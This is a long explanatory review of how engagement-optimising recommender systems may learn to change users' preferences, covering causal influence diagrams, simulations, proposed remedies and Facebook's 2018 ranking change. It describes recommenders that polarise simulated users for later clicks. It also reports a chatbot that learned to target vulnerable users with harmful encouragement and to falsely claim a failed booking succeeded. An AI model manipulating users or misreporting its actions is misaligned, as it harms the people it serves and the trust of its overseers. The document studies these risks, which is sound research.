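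The example uses numbers chosen to make the detour attractive. If three hostile posts raised the later click rate only from 0.40 to 0.41, the recommender would still lose 0.9 clicks on those posts, and it would need 90 more recommendations to make up the loss. Over 200 recommendations, the detour would bring in about 81 clicks instead of 80, a smaller difference than the chance variation in one user's total, which is about seven clicks in either direction.

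A large platform could detect the effect despite this much noise if it tested this particular detour. If users were identical, it would need about 660 in each group for an 80% chance of detection, and if they also differed in how much they click, it might need several thousand. Finding the detour is harder. Ten recommendations drawn from two kinds of post can form 1,024 sequences, and with a thousand candidates at each step there are 10³⁰, so a recommender has to generalise from similar sequences. It could easily miss one that starts with three bad recommendations. Freitas-Groff's doubts are therefore strongest for elaborate manipulation that reduces clicks at first, and weaker for something simple, such as showing slightly more of one topic every day.

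He also distinguished between changing what people want and changing what they know. A recommender that introduces someone to a new YouTube channel may get many more clicks from them, but the person may have wanted such videos all along. He posted the question on the Effective Altruism Forum as zdgroff (2021), and Ozzie Gooen replied that the line between the two is thin and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on. The distinction matters for whether anyone should object to the change, but it doesn't affect what a recommender does if it earns the same clicks either way.

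Another commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation of extreme feeds: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them, and it makes them more extreme. In the example, the user would click on hostile posts with probability 0.5 from the start. Even a myopic recommender would then show those posts, and the user would become just as partisan, although the recommender's objective would not reward the change. Freitas-Groff agreed that this explanation deserved priority.

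The same commenter, Reallyeli, suggested telling the explanations apart by asking whether training would select a recommender that showed fewer extreme posts if those posts did not make people's views more predictable. Reallyeli guessed that it would not. Freitas-Groff had proposed giving a recommender to one group of people but not another, then putting both groups in the same environment to check whether the first had become more predictable. That would test whether recommenders change people, but not whether they do so because the engagement objective rewards it.

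### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to reason about such incentives without specifying every number. These diagrams show a decision problem, with arrows for cause and effect. A square marks what the system decides, a diamond marks what its designers reward, and circles mark everything else. An arrow into the square shows what information the system has when it decides.

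Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, drew one for a recommender. The user's original opinions shape a model of those opinions, which the recommender consults when it picks posts. The posts, together with the original opinions, determine the user's influenced opinions, and these affect how often the user clicks. One route through the diagram matters most here:

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

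Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. It means, roughly, that the system's choice can affect its reward by way of the opinions. Their exact definition asks about a hypothetical. Take a recommender that is already doing as well as possible, and keep its posts as they are. Now give the user the opinions that some other choice of posts would have produced. If expected clicks change, and this holds for every best policy, there is an instrumental control incentive:

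E[clicks, with opinions as the other posts would have made them] ≠ E[clicks]

In the ten-recommendation example, the best policy is the detour, which earns 5.2 clicks. If the user saw the same posts but held the opinions that ten agreeable posts would have left them with, the total would be 3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.4 = 3.1 clicks. Because the two totals differ, there is an incentive to change the user's opinions.

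An instrumental control incentive also exists with only five recommendations, even though showing hostile posts first to change the user's opinions earns fewer clicks overall. The best policy shows five agreeable posts for 2.0 clicks. If, after the first three agreeable posts, the user somehow had the opinions that three hostile posts produce, the last two posts would get more clicks and the total would be 2.6. The incentive therefore shows that changed opinions would affect the reward, but not that changing them is worth the clicks lost in doing so.

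Everitt and colleagues proved that a system can have an incentive to influence a variable only if the diagram contains a path from the decision through that variable to the reward. If such a path exists, at least some choice of numbers creates the incentive. An analyst can therefore use a diagram to rule out tampering for a whole class of designs, but not to show that a given recommender would gain from it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of two incentives, which is the subject of Freitas-Groff's objection. The method also requires the analyst to know what causes what.

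The definition excludes two things that people might confuse with tampering. A recommender would get more clicks if it could choose the user's original opinions, but its posts can't affect those, so it has no incentive to try. And if every high-scoring policy happens to make people sleep badly, but lost sleep doesn't affect clicks, the harm is a side effect.

A myopic recommender is rewarded only for a click on the next post, so a change in the user's opinion after that click can't affect its reward. It can still gain by changing the user's feelings in the few seconds before each click, for instance with a headline that makes someone angry enough to open the article.

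### Tampering that is learnable and tampering that is exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans applied these diagrams to recommenders built with reinforcement learning. Such a system works from a state, which is mostly a record of how the user responded to recent recommendations. They argue that this record leaves out important information, such as why the user clicked. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, even though Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

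The diagram therefore needs another variable, which Kasirzadeh and Evans write as θᵀ, for the interests that the record doesn't capture. These interests affect what the user does next, and recommendations may change them. So a recommendation can affect later reward through two kinds of path. Designers want the system to use the kind that passes only through recorded behaviour, as when someone sees a good article and clicks on it. The other kind passes through θᵀ and makes tampering possible.

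Kasirzadeh and Evans then give two definitions:

- User tampering is **learnable** if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests. This requires an instrumental control incentive on them, and also that influencing them in some particular way would raise the expected reward.
- A recommender **exploits** user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same learning process would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

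In the example, tampering is learnable with ten recommendations and a long horizon, because the detour raises the total from 4.0 to 5.2. With five recommendations the detour lowers the total, so tampering is not learnable on the natural reading of the definition, even though the diagram is the same. The test for exploitation is a comparison with hypothetical users whose tastes never change. Training on those users would produce a recommender that shows only agreeable posts. If training on the original users produces a recommender that starts with hostile posts, that recommender exploits tampering.

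This comparison has the same form as reallyeli's test and the test for agency that Kenton and colleagues proposed, in which an investigator changes the effects of a system's actions and checks whether its policy changes. The comparison excludes a recommender that shows extreme posts only because people click on them, since that recommender would behave the same way if users' tastes never changed.

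The definition of exploitation is also broad enough to cover a music service that plays someone easy jazz so that they will enjoy difficult jazz later, and a news app that holds back a dull article to avoid putting the reader off the subject. Many people would welcome both. The definition also does not account for chance. Two runs of the same training process can end in slightly different policies, so in practice an investigator would have to compare averages over many runs. Nobody can make real users immune to influence, so the full comparison is possible only with simulated users, such as those Kasirzadeh and Evans used to train their own recommender.

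### Why the reward stays the same

Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with an earlier suggestion by Everitt and a co-author that manipulation on social media might be a form of reward tampering. Tampering with users can seem like tampering with the reward because the user's reaction decides whether a recommendation counts as a success.

In reward tampering, the designers have a fixed standard in mind, but the system earns reward according to its own estimate of that standard, which it can change. It changes the estimate to score highly on results the designers would have marked down. A recommender would do something similar if it could edit X's formula so that a like counted for 50 instead of 0.5.

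A recommender that makes its user more partisan changes how the user responds to a given post. The reward formula still gives each click the same value, and the user really does click more. The user is part of the environment in which the system acts, and in reinforcement learning the rule for how the environment responds to an action is called the transition function. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore class user tampering as transition tampering.

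The classification matters because several proposed fixes for reward tampering do not work for recommenders. These fixes assume that the hidden standard does not affect what the system observes next. For a recommender, that standard is the user's interests, which must affect what the system observes because it learns about them from clicks. If engineers removed all trace of past success from the state, the system would have nothing to learn from.

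If a company treats clicks as a measure of what users value, then a system that changes what users value has arguably changed the measure, even though the formula is the same. Krueger and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise wherever engineers train on human feedback, because people with altered preferences may be easier to please. A platform that replaced clicks with survey answers would still have this problem, because the posts it showed could change users' opinions and therefore their answers.

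### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues treat tampering as one kind of auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A system that warns drivers of collisions causes this kind of shift, because drivers who heed the warning don't crash, and its designers want that effect. Snow also changes the data that a crash-prediction system receives, but that shift isn't auto-induced, because the system didn't cause the snow.

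A recommender can cause such a shift by changing its users' interests or by changing who its users are. Suppose half the people on a platform click on 60% of posts and the other half click on 20%, so the average is 40%. If the second group gets fed up and leaves, the average rises to 60%, although nobody's taste has changed and the platform gets fewer clicks in total. Similarly, a recommender judged on the accuracy of its predictions would do better if users who are hard to predict left.

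An incentive can exist without having any effect on what a system does, and Krueger and colleagues separate three stages. An incentive is **present** if the behaviour would improve performance. It is **revealed** to a learner that would pick up the behaviour, more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training; otherwise it is hidden. It is **pursued** if the learner actually behaves that way. Applied to the detour, with total clicks as the measure of performance, this gives:

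| Recommender | Present? | Revealed? | Pursued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, five recommendations | No | No | No |
| Myopic, ten recommendations | Yes | No | No |
| Long-horizon, ten recommendations, never tried three hostile posts in a row | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long-horizon, ten recommendations, fully trained | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Russell infers from the existence of an incentive to change users that systems pursue it. Freitas-Groff can accept that the incentive exists, and even that it is revealed to some systems, while denying that any of them pursues it.

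Good behaviour is weak evidence that a recommender is safe. If a recommender never changes users to increase engagement, an engineer can't tell whether its design hides the incentive to do so or whether it hasn't had enough training. In the second case, a larger model or another month of data could change its behaviour.

A change to the training method can also reveal an incentive. Krueger and colleagues studied population-based training, in which engineers train several learners side by side and regularly replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner may be myopic, but the selection is based on performance over a longer period, so it can favour a learner that has made its own users easier to predict. The researchers found this effect in simple simulated environments.

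A platform's launch tests can reveal the incentive in a similar way, because the winning variant may be the one that changed its users most profitably. The comparison with population-based training is loose, since that method makes many selections automatically, while a company tests a limited number of variants that its engineers thought of. Still, a company that uses a myopic formula, as X does, may respond to the incentive through its launch tests.

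### Rewarding predicted clicks instead

Designers could try to break the path from posts through opinions to reward. They can't stop posts from influencing people, as Carey and colleagues observed, but they can change what they reward. Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, and Everitt and colleagues repeated the proposal in 2021. Real clicks no longer count, so changing the user's opinions has no effect on the recommender's reward.

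In the example, a model of the original user scores every agreeable post 0.4 and every hostile post 0.1, regardless of which posts came before. The detour then scores 3.1, while ten agreeable posts score 4.0, so even a long-horizon recommender has no incentive to change the user's politics. It is still rewarded for finding posts the user would like.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues later showed that this can fail, depending on how the model of the user is trained. Companies usually train it on the behaviour of past users. Suppose the training data consist of complete sequences of ten posts and the clicks they received. Past users whose sequence began with three hostile posts clicked 5.2 times on average, so the model predicts 5.2 clicks for that sequence and 4.0 for ten agreeable posts. The recommender therefore still shows the hostile posts first, because the predicted clicks already include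 the effect of changing the user.

The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not the predictions include that effect, so Kenton and colleagues add a second layer, with a node for the rule that governs each variable. One of these rules describes how people's opinions respond to posts. If it changed, past users would have behaved differently, the model trained on them would make different predictions, and the recommender would learn a different policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the recommender is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its reward never depends on the present user's opinions. They conclude that analysts can trust the simpler diagrams only when the rules for everything except the decisions are independent of other rules.

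This corrects the diagram more than the proposal. Carey and colleagues had already warned that the predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions, and suggested training the model on users who each see only one post. Everitt and colleagues wrote much the same and, according to Kenton and colleagues, probably had such a model in mind. But a company would have to make a deliberate effort to build one. X's prediction model, for example, takes the user's recent history as an input and learns from what people did in their feeds. If engineers used such a model to score a long sequence of posts, it could predict more clicks on agreeable posts after a run of hostile ones, and the incentive would return.

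Even a well-built model goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender. A recommender tied to the user's original opinions would serve them poorly, because it would keep showing them almost no political content. Updating the model periodically would help, but an update can't easily distinguish interests that people developed by themselves from those that the recommender caused.

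Suppose the company updates the model after the fifth of the ten recommendations. The detour now scores 0.3 for the hostile posts, 0.8 for two agreeable posts under the old model and 3.5 for five more under the new one, for a total of 4.6, which beats 4.0. The company could prevent this by having the recommender count only rewards before the next update, but it would lose much of what it wanted from a long horizon. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that there is no quick fix, and that a real solution needs a better understanding of how preferences change naturally.

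Removing the incentive to change users would not stop recommendations from changing them. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no reason to change its users' preferences also has no reason to preserve them. They think this is often better, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. But removing the incentive does not protect users when the posts they already click on harden their views. If the original user clicked on hostile posts with probability 0.5, a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks would show those posts from the first screen. Carroll and colleagues' proposal would also apply in this case, because they want designers to estimate how far a recommender will shift its users' preferences before deploying it, whether or not it gains from the shift.

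## Simulations and laboratory experiments

Most research on user tampering relies on simulated users. The researcher writes rules for how these users click and how posts change them, and can make them immune to influence with one line of code. The researcher then trains a recommender on the simulated users and examines what it learned. Such an experiment can show that a recommender trained in a particular way learns to change users when the simulation allows it, but other evidence is needed to establish whether real people can be changed in the same way.

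### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

Krueger and colleagues began with two problems so simple that a learner would almost certainly exploit any opportunity its training revealed. In the prediction problem, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers and is penalised for squared error. Both numbers average zero, so guessing zero minimises the expected error in each round. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other is not random in the next round and is trivial to predict. Using this loophole raises the current expected error by at least 0.25 (0.5²) but reduces later error. An ordinary learner, which adjusts its guesses to reduce the current error, ignored the loophole.

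The researchers then put the same kind of learner inside an outer loop, the population-based training described above. In large populations, the learners now often guessed above 0.5. Learners that happened to use the loophole had easier numbers to predict by the time the outer loop compared the population, so the loop copied those learners.

The test for short-sighted learners is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

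| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in either row, so a learner that counts only the current reward should always defect, and will average −0.5. One that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating resembles changing a user because it lowers the current reward but raises later ones, so a learner passes the test by defecting. Short-sighted learners passed without the outer loop but often failed with it, especially when the population was large and the loop replaced learners frequently.

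The learners failed to stay myopic even when the outer loop compared them after every round, which made its time horizon no longer than theirs. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round, so the loop credits its current policy with a reward that its earlier cooperation produced. The same misattribution can occur without an outer loop. Q-learning is a common form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. The researchers set its discount factor γ to zero so that it would ignore all future reward, but it still learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This required a contrived start, with a false memory and a fixed opening state, and without it the learner always defected. The failure may therefore be rare, but setting γ to zero does not guarantee a myopic recommender.

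### A news feed that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article they will click, and the feed puts an article of that type on top. The user's interest in that type then rises, whether or not they liked the article. Users of their type also visit more or less often, depending on how much the article interested them. The network is trained only to predict clicks and gets no reward for changing users.

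The team trained twenty such recommenders separately and another twenty inside an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. With the loop, accuracy rose faster, users' interests shifted sooner and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

Users in this simulated feed change regardless of what the recommender does. The researchers emphasise that this shift happens "by construction" and that their finding is the extra shift that the loop adds. Accuracy could explain some of that extra shift, because an accurate recommender shows people their favourite topic more often, and the simulation's rules turn that exposure into a stronger taste. So the researchers also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with the loop changed users more,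 which suggests that the loop was selecting for the change itself. Below 60%, they changed users less. This pattern held only when the researchers set the mix of users to change faster than the users' interests.

### Polarising users first and pleasing them later

The recommenders in that feed could not plan. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained one that could. It makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. A click on the last post is worth almost as much to it as a click on the first. These are the five users and their initial chances of clicking:

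| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender has no access to this table, only to a tally of what it has shown and what the user clicked. Whenever it shows a partisan user a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies that user's chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping that chance at 0.75. Posts never change centrists or make anyone more moderate.

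After training, the recommender followed the same plan with both left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session it showed mostly left-wing and centrist posts, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users had become more likely to click. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It used the same three phases with simulated partisans it had never encountered in training.

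The centrist got posts that matched their tastes. This is the most informative result in the study because it approximates the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of exploitation, between users whom posts can change and users whom they can't. If the opposing posts had been random exploration, the centrist should have received a similar run of posts that didn't match their tastes. The comparison is imperfect because the centrist also has different tastes from the partisans, so partisans immune to influence would have been a better control group.

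Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a crude alternative, which recommends ten posts at random and then recommends only the source with the highest click rate. It performed about as well as the trained recommender. They find this worrying, because training kept converging on a harmful policy when other policies performed nearly as well. But the alternative also polarises partisans, though unintentionally, because its ten random posts include on average 3.3 from the opposing side.

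Profiling can also single out a small minority, at least in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. It learned to encourage drug use and violence, and to claim that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed, if the simulated users approved of such answers. In therapy conversations where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it identified those users from hints in their background, encouraged them, and gave everyone else proper advice. The hints were fairly broad, since the researchers had asked for background details implying that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The researchers tried adding safety training and, separately, using a second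 model to filter out bad conversations. Both methods worked only partly, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### Remedies that remove the incentive

Krueger and colleagues rotated their learners through copies of the same environment, so that if a learner made the next round easier, a different learner would benefit. This nearly eliminated the problem in both tests, but with only ten learners and a comparison after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

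In the news feed, swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in users, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the feed start out identical but grow apart, so each swap gives a recommender readers whose tastes differ from those it has just learned. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, identified another weakness: each recommender eventually returns to an audience it has already shaped, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. When they ran the same feed, swapping at first reduced the change in users because the recommenders learned slowly, but later increased it because the recommenders became more accurate than they were without swapping.

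Farquhar and colleagues proposed altering the score instead, so that a recommender gets no credit for clicks it gains by changing the user's opinions. They illustrated the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 point for taking the long route and 10 for the short one, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but the modified agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long route.

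If the person ends up in the river by accident, the modified agent does take the short way. By analogy, a modified recommender would not make someone partisan to get more clicks later, but it would show partisan posts to someone who was already partisan.

To apply this to the news feed, the designers have to say what users' interests would have been without the recommender's influence. Farquhar and colleagues tried three answers:

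- interests stay as they were at the start, which amounts to the earlier proposal to reward clicks predicted from the user's original opinions
- interests develop as they would under random recommendations
- each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step

The researchers used these supposed interests when the outer loop compared recommenders. Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the change in users' interests by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The mix of users changed as fast as before, because the researchers considered it legitimate to win people's loyalty with good service.

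Interests still drifted, and even a random recommender caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm there, and their method is safe only for stable parts. Interests in this feed aren't stable, because every accurate recommendation strengthens the taste it caters to. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but admit that stability is hard to prove.

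The method is also hard to apply in practice. Its score depends on how the same person would have developed under different recommendations, and no experiment can measure that effect beyond a single step. Farquhar and colleagues could calculate it because they had the program that generated the simulated users. A platform would need a model of how its users' preferences change.

### Learning how preferences move and penalising unusual shifts

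Carroll and colleagues tried to use the kind of data platforms already have to learn a model of how users' preferences change. They simulated users choosing from lists of items, and recorded 10,000 sequences of ten choices under a mixture of recommenders. A neural network then learned to infer each user's preferences from only the lists, the choices and an assumption about how people choose given their preferences. Its estimates were almost as good as those of a method that knew the true rules for how preferences change.

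To decide which preference changes are acceptable, Carroll and colleagues listed two "safe" paths rather than defining a good change. In one, preferences stay as they were; in the other, they develop as they would under random recommendations. Large departures from both were treated as suspect. Each recommender gets an engagement score for how well its items suit the user's current preferences, and two safety scores for how well the same items would have suited that user on each safe path. The penalised recommenders learned to raise all three scores together, with equal weight.

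| Recommender | Engagement | Safety score: original preferences | Safety score: preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement. It moved almost all users to one small region of tastes, and the items it recommended there would have had no value to them under their original tastes. The myopic recommender moved users towards the same region, but less strongly. With random recommendations, users drifted the other way.

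The penalty raised the safety scores as intended, but it also reduced engagement. The long-horizon recommender's engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which left it below even the unpenalised myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. Because the penalised recommenders were trained on the safety scores, their higher scores show that the training succeeded, but not that users were better off. A user who came to love jazz through good recommendations would count as a departure from both safe paths, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

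The researchers could read the true scores directly, but a platform would have to rely on the learned model. That model overrated the worst recommender, the unpenalised long-horizon one, giving it a sum of 8.91 instead of 6.33 and a first safety score of 1.28 instead of −0.08. It still ranked the penalised version well above the unpenalised one. When the researchers trained a penalised recommender entirely on the learned model and then tested it on the original simulated users, it scored 15.52, nearly as high as the one trained directly on those users.

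*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar idea in the form of two limits on how far a system may move a person's preferences. One limits the total change compared with a baseline policy, and the other limits the change in a single step. These limits could allow a gradual change but block a sudden one, though someone still has to choose the baseline.

### The objection that the experimenters wrote the result in

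In all of these recommender simulations, the researchers assumed from the start that posts change users, and in most they also assumed that some changes bring in more clicks. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. Kasirzadeh and Evans went further by using plain Q-learning instead of the deep version that large platforms would need, because the plain version is certain to approach the best policy eventually, while a deep one might have settled on a harmless policy. Their simulation made tampering the best policy, so the recommender was almost certain to find it.

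Kasirzadeh and Evans's result depends on the size of the polarising factor, as a calculation for the strong-left user shows. Suppose the recommender already knows this user's politics. Showing thirty left-wing posts then gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing post raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 10%, showing seven right-wing posts first raises that chance from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75, and the session gets 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks. If each raises it by 3%, showing right-wing posts first gains at most a tenth of a click. Below about 2.6% it gains nothing, so the same algorithm would have had no reward-increasing polarisation strategy to find. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the direction of the effect from research on people, but they set its size themselves.

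In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated users whose beliefs move towards posts close to their own views and away from distant ones, and who leave if they see too little that interests them. Sparr trained a deep Q-learning recommender to get clicks over sessions of up to 500 posts. The recommender moved beliefs only slightly on average, but gathered them around two moderate positions. Its click rate was 0.60, compared with 0.61 for a simple recommender that sampled categories for the first 25 posts and then chose the most popular one.

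The likely reason is Sparr's formula for clicks, which depends on the distance between the user's belief and the post's slant. An extreme user shown extreme posts clicks as often as a moderate user shown moderate posts, so a recommender gains little by turning one into the other. The deep learner may also have missed a strategy for getting more clicks that plain Q-learning would have found.

Sparr then rewarded another recommender only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts. It first showed users posts close to their own views, then moved on to extreme ones, and drove most users to one end of the spectrum or the other. Its click rate was 0.59, and 18% of users left, compared with 15% under the recommender rewarded simply for clicks. In this simulation, a platform owner who wanted to polarise people could have done so with almost no loss of clicks, even though a recommender rewarded simply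 for clicks had no incentive to polarise them.

Most of these simulated users are also passive. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled people who notice that their opinions are drifting and click less. In their model, a person who clicks ends up with a weighted average of their original opinion, their latest opinion and the slant of the post. Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and a firm opponent of some law (−1) sees only posts in favour of it (+1). If they click on every post, their opinion x settles where x = 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2x + 0.5 × 1, so x = 0.25 and they become a mild supporter. If they click less whenever their opinion is more than 0.5 from where it began, they remain an opponent and the platform loses clicks.

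This result also depends partly on an assumption, because Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that people return to their original opinion when they stop clicking. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to users who click at random rates and to recommenders that draw on users' social networks. Either way, tampering that is profitable when users are passive could lose money when they are watchful.

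### Simulated users built from data and language models

One response is to learn simulated users' behaviour from data. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model trained to predict engagement from people's histories. To check the model, its developers changed five-star ratings in some histories to one star, which changed the predicted engagement. They then let recommenders interact with the model for ten turns and compared the total rewards. A long-horizon recommender needs a model that responds to history in this way to learn tampering, but total reward alone doesn't show whether a recommender matched users better or changed them.

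Building a simulator from real data also doesn't guarantee that its simulated users will differ realistically. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) examined KuaiSim, a simulator built from a video app's logs, and found that simulated clicks varied little between users, while likes depended more on each user's preferences. A recommender trained only on those clicks would learn little about profiling, however real viewers behave.

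Other researchers use language models to simulate users instead of writing a formula for how people react. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) describes a small platform simulated this way, built to test whether polarisation and unequal attention appear and whether six remedies help. The remedies include a chronological feed and one that favours posts showing empathy and reasoning. *PolicySim* (2026) trains its language models to act as social media users instead of only prompting them, so that platforms can test interventions before deploying them.

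The objection applies here too, because someone still designs the feed. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) uses a feed that mildly favours posts matching a user's interests. The paper acknowledges that this choice could itself produce echo chambers, so it varies the feed's size and weights to test whether its results hold.

Language models may also respond like people for the wrong reasons. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), moving news up the feed had by far the largest effect, with simulated users engaging with news more than four times as often as under either of two other interventions. People, who scroll through a feed, also pay more attention to the top. A language model receives the whole feed as one long text, and may favour the top because it tends to treat different parts of a long text unequally. The researchers therefore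 recommend using such simulations to generate predictions and then testing those predictions on people.

### People on a mock news site

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), a team in Barcelona, followed roughly this order with much simpler simulated users. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, they first measured how people respond to a ranked list, then simulated what would happen if those responses determined the ranking, and then tried such a ranking with new participants.

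In May and June 2025, 432 Americans each saw four lists of ten news articles, on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. The articles in a list all covered the same event, appeared in random order and were labelled with their political slant. Participants had to open one article, and could then say whether they would like or share it. On average, each step up the list brought an article 9% more clicks. People preferred articles from their own part of the political spectrum. Those at the far left and far right said they would like or share about half of what they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

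Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed in response to what earlier participants did. In the neutral version, each click gave the article one point, and everybody saw the same ranking. In the engagement version, a click followed by a like or share gave it 101 points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing users each had a ranking based only on their own group's activity. The researchers ran 24 separate lists, each with about 250 visits.

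Left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often in the engagement version, mostly in place of centrist articles. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. In the neutral lists, centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 out of 10. In the engagement version they fell to 3.9 for left-wing users and 5.5 for right-wing ones, while far-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2 for right-wing users. D'Ignazi and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which people with extreme views like and share more, their likes lift extreme articles, and more moderate people on the same side then click on the articles at the top.

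The simulation had predicted most of these results. Across the four topics and two versions, its predictions of how extreme people's choices would be had a correlation of 0.88 with the results. This supports measuring users' behaviour before simulating it, though the team measured only how people click, which is much easier to observe than how their preferences change.

There are reasons for caution about the size of the effect. Each topic had only three lists per version, and clicks within a list are not independent, because earlier ones influence later ones. The pattern held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of ten to fifty, but they had too few lists to test it list by list. The increase was significant for some topics but not all. The experiment also combined an extreme reward, 101 points, with full personalisation. Only the simulations separate the two, and in those personalisation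 had the larger effect on polarisation.

D'Ignazi and colleagues think the effect could be stronger on real platforms, which collect richer signals than one like or share per article. It could also be weaker, since their participants were paid, had to click on something and gave only hypothetical likes.

The experiment supports the claim that engagement is a poor proxy much more strongly than the claim about changing users. The ranking was a running count that did not model users or plan ahead. Nobody measured whether opinions changed, and each participant saw only one list per topic, so the ranking could not have changed a person in a way that led to more clicks from them later.

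## What company records show about unintended amplification

D'Ignazi and colleagues liken their engagement ranking to a change Facebook made to its News Feed in January 2018, when it began ranking posts by the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) it expected them to produce. They interpret this change as having raised both the reward for active engagement and the degree of personalisation.

Facebook's staff wrote to each other about the results over the next few years. Frances Haugen, who worked on the company's Civic Integrity team, copied more than 1,300 internal documents before she left in 2021 and passed them to Congress and the press. Outsiders can therefore compare what the company wanted, what it rewarded and what its own researchers found. They can also ask whether each bad result was unforeseen, foreseen and tolerated, or wanted. The answer can change as staff learn more.

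### What Facebook wanted

Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed*, said publicly that the update was meant to increase connection with people and reduce solitary consumption of media. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research indicating that passively watching video was worse for well-being than interacting with others. He predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook because of the update.

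A second motive was the fear among Facebook staff that users would eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017, and that people had for years been writing fewer posts of their own. Staff never worked out why the numbers were falling, though they came to suspect professional video.

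These motives are compatible as long as conversation is good for people and also keeps them on Facebook. A quarrel serves only one of them, because it produces many comments without bringing people closer.

### How staff chose the points

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments that had given some people's posts a few more likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts those people would then write. The scale for the first half of 2018 was:

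| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |
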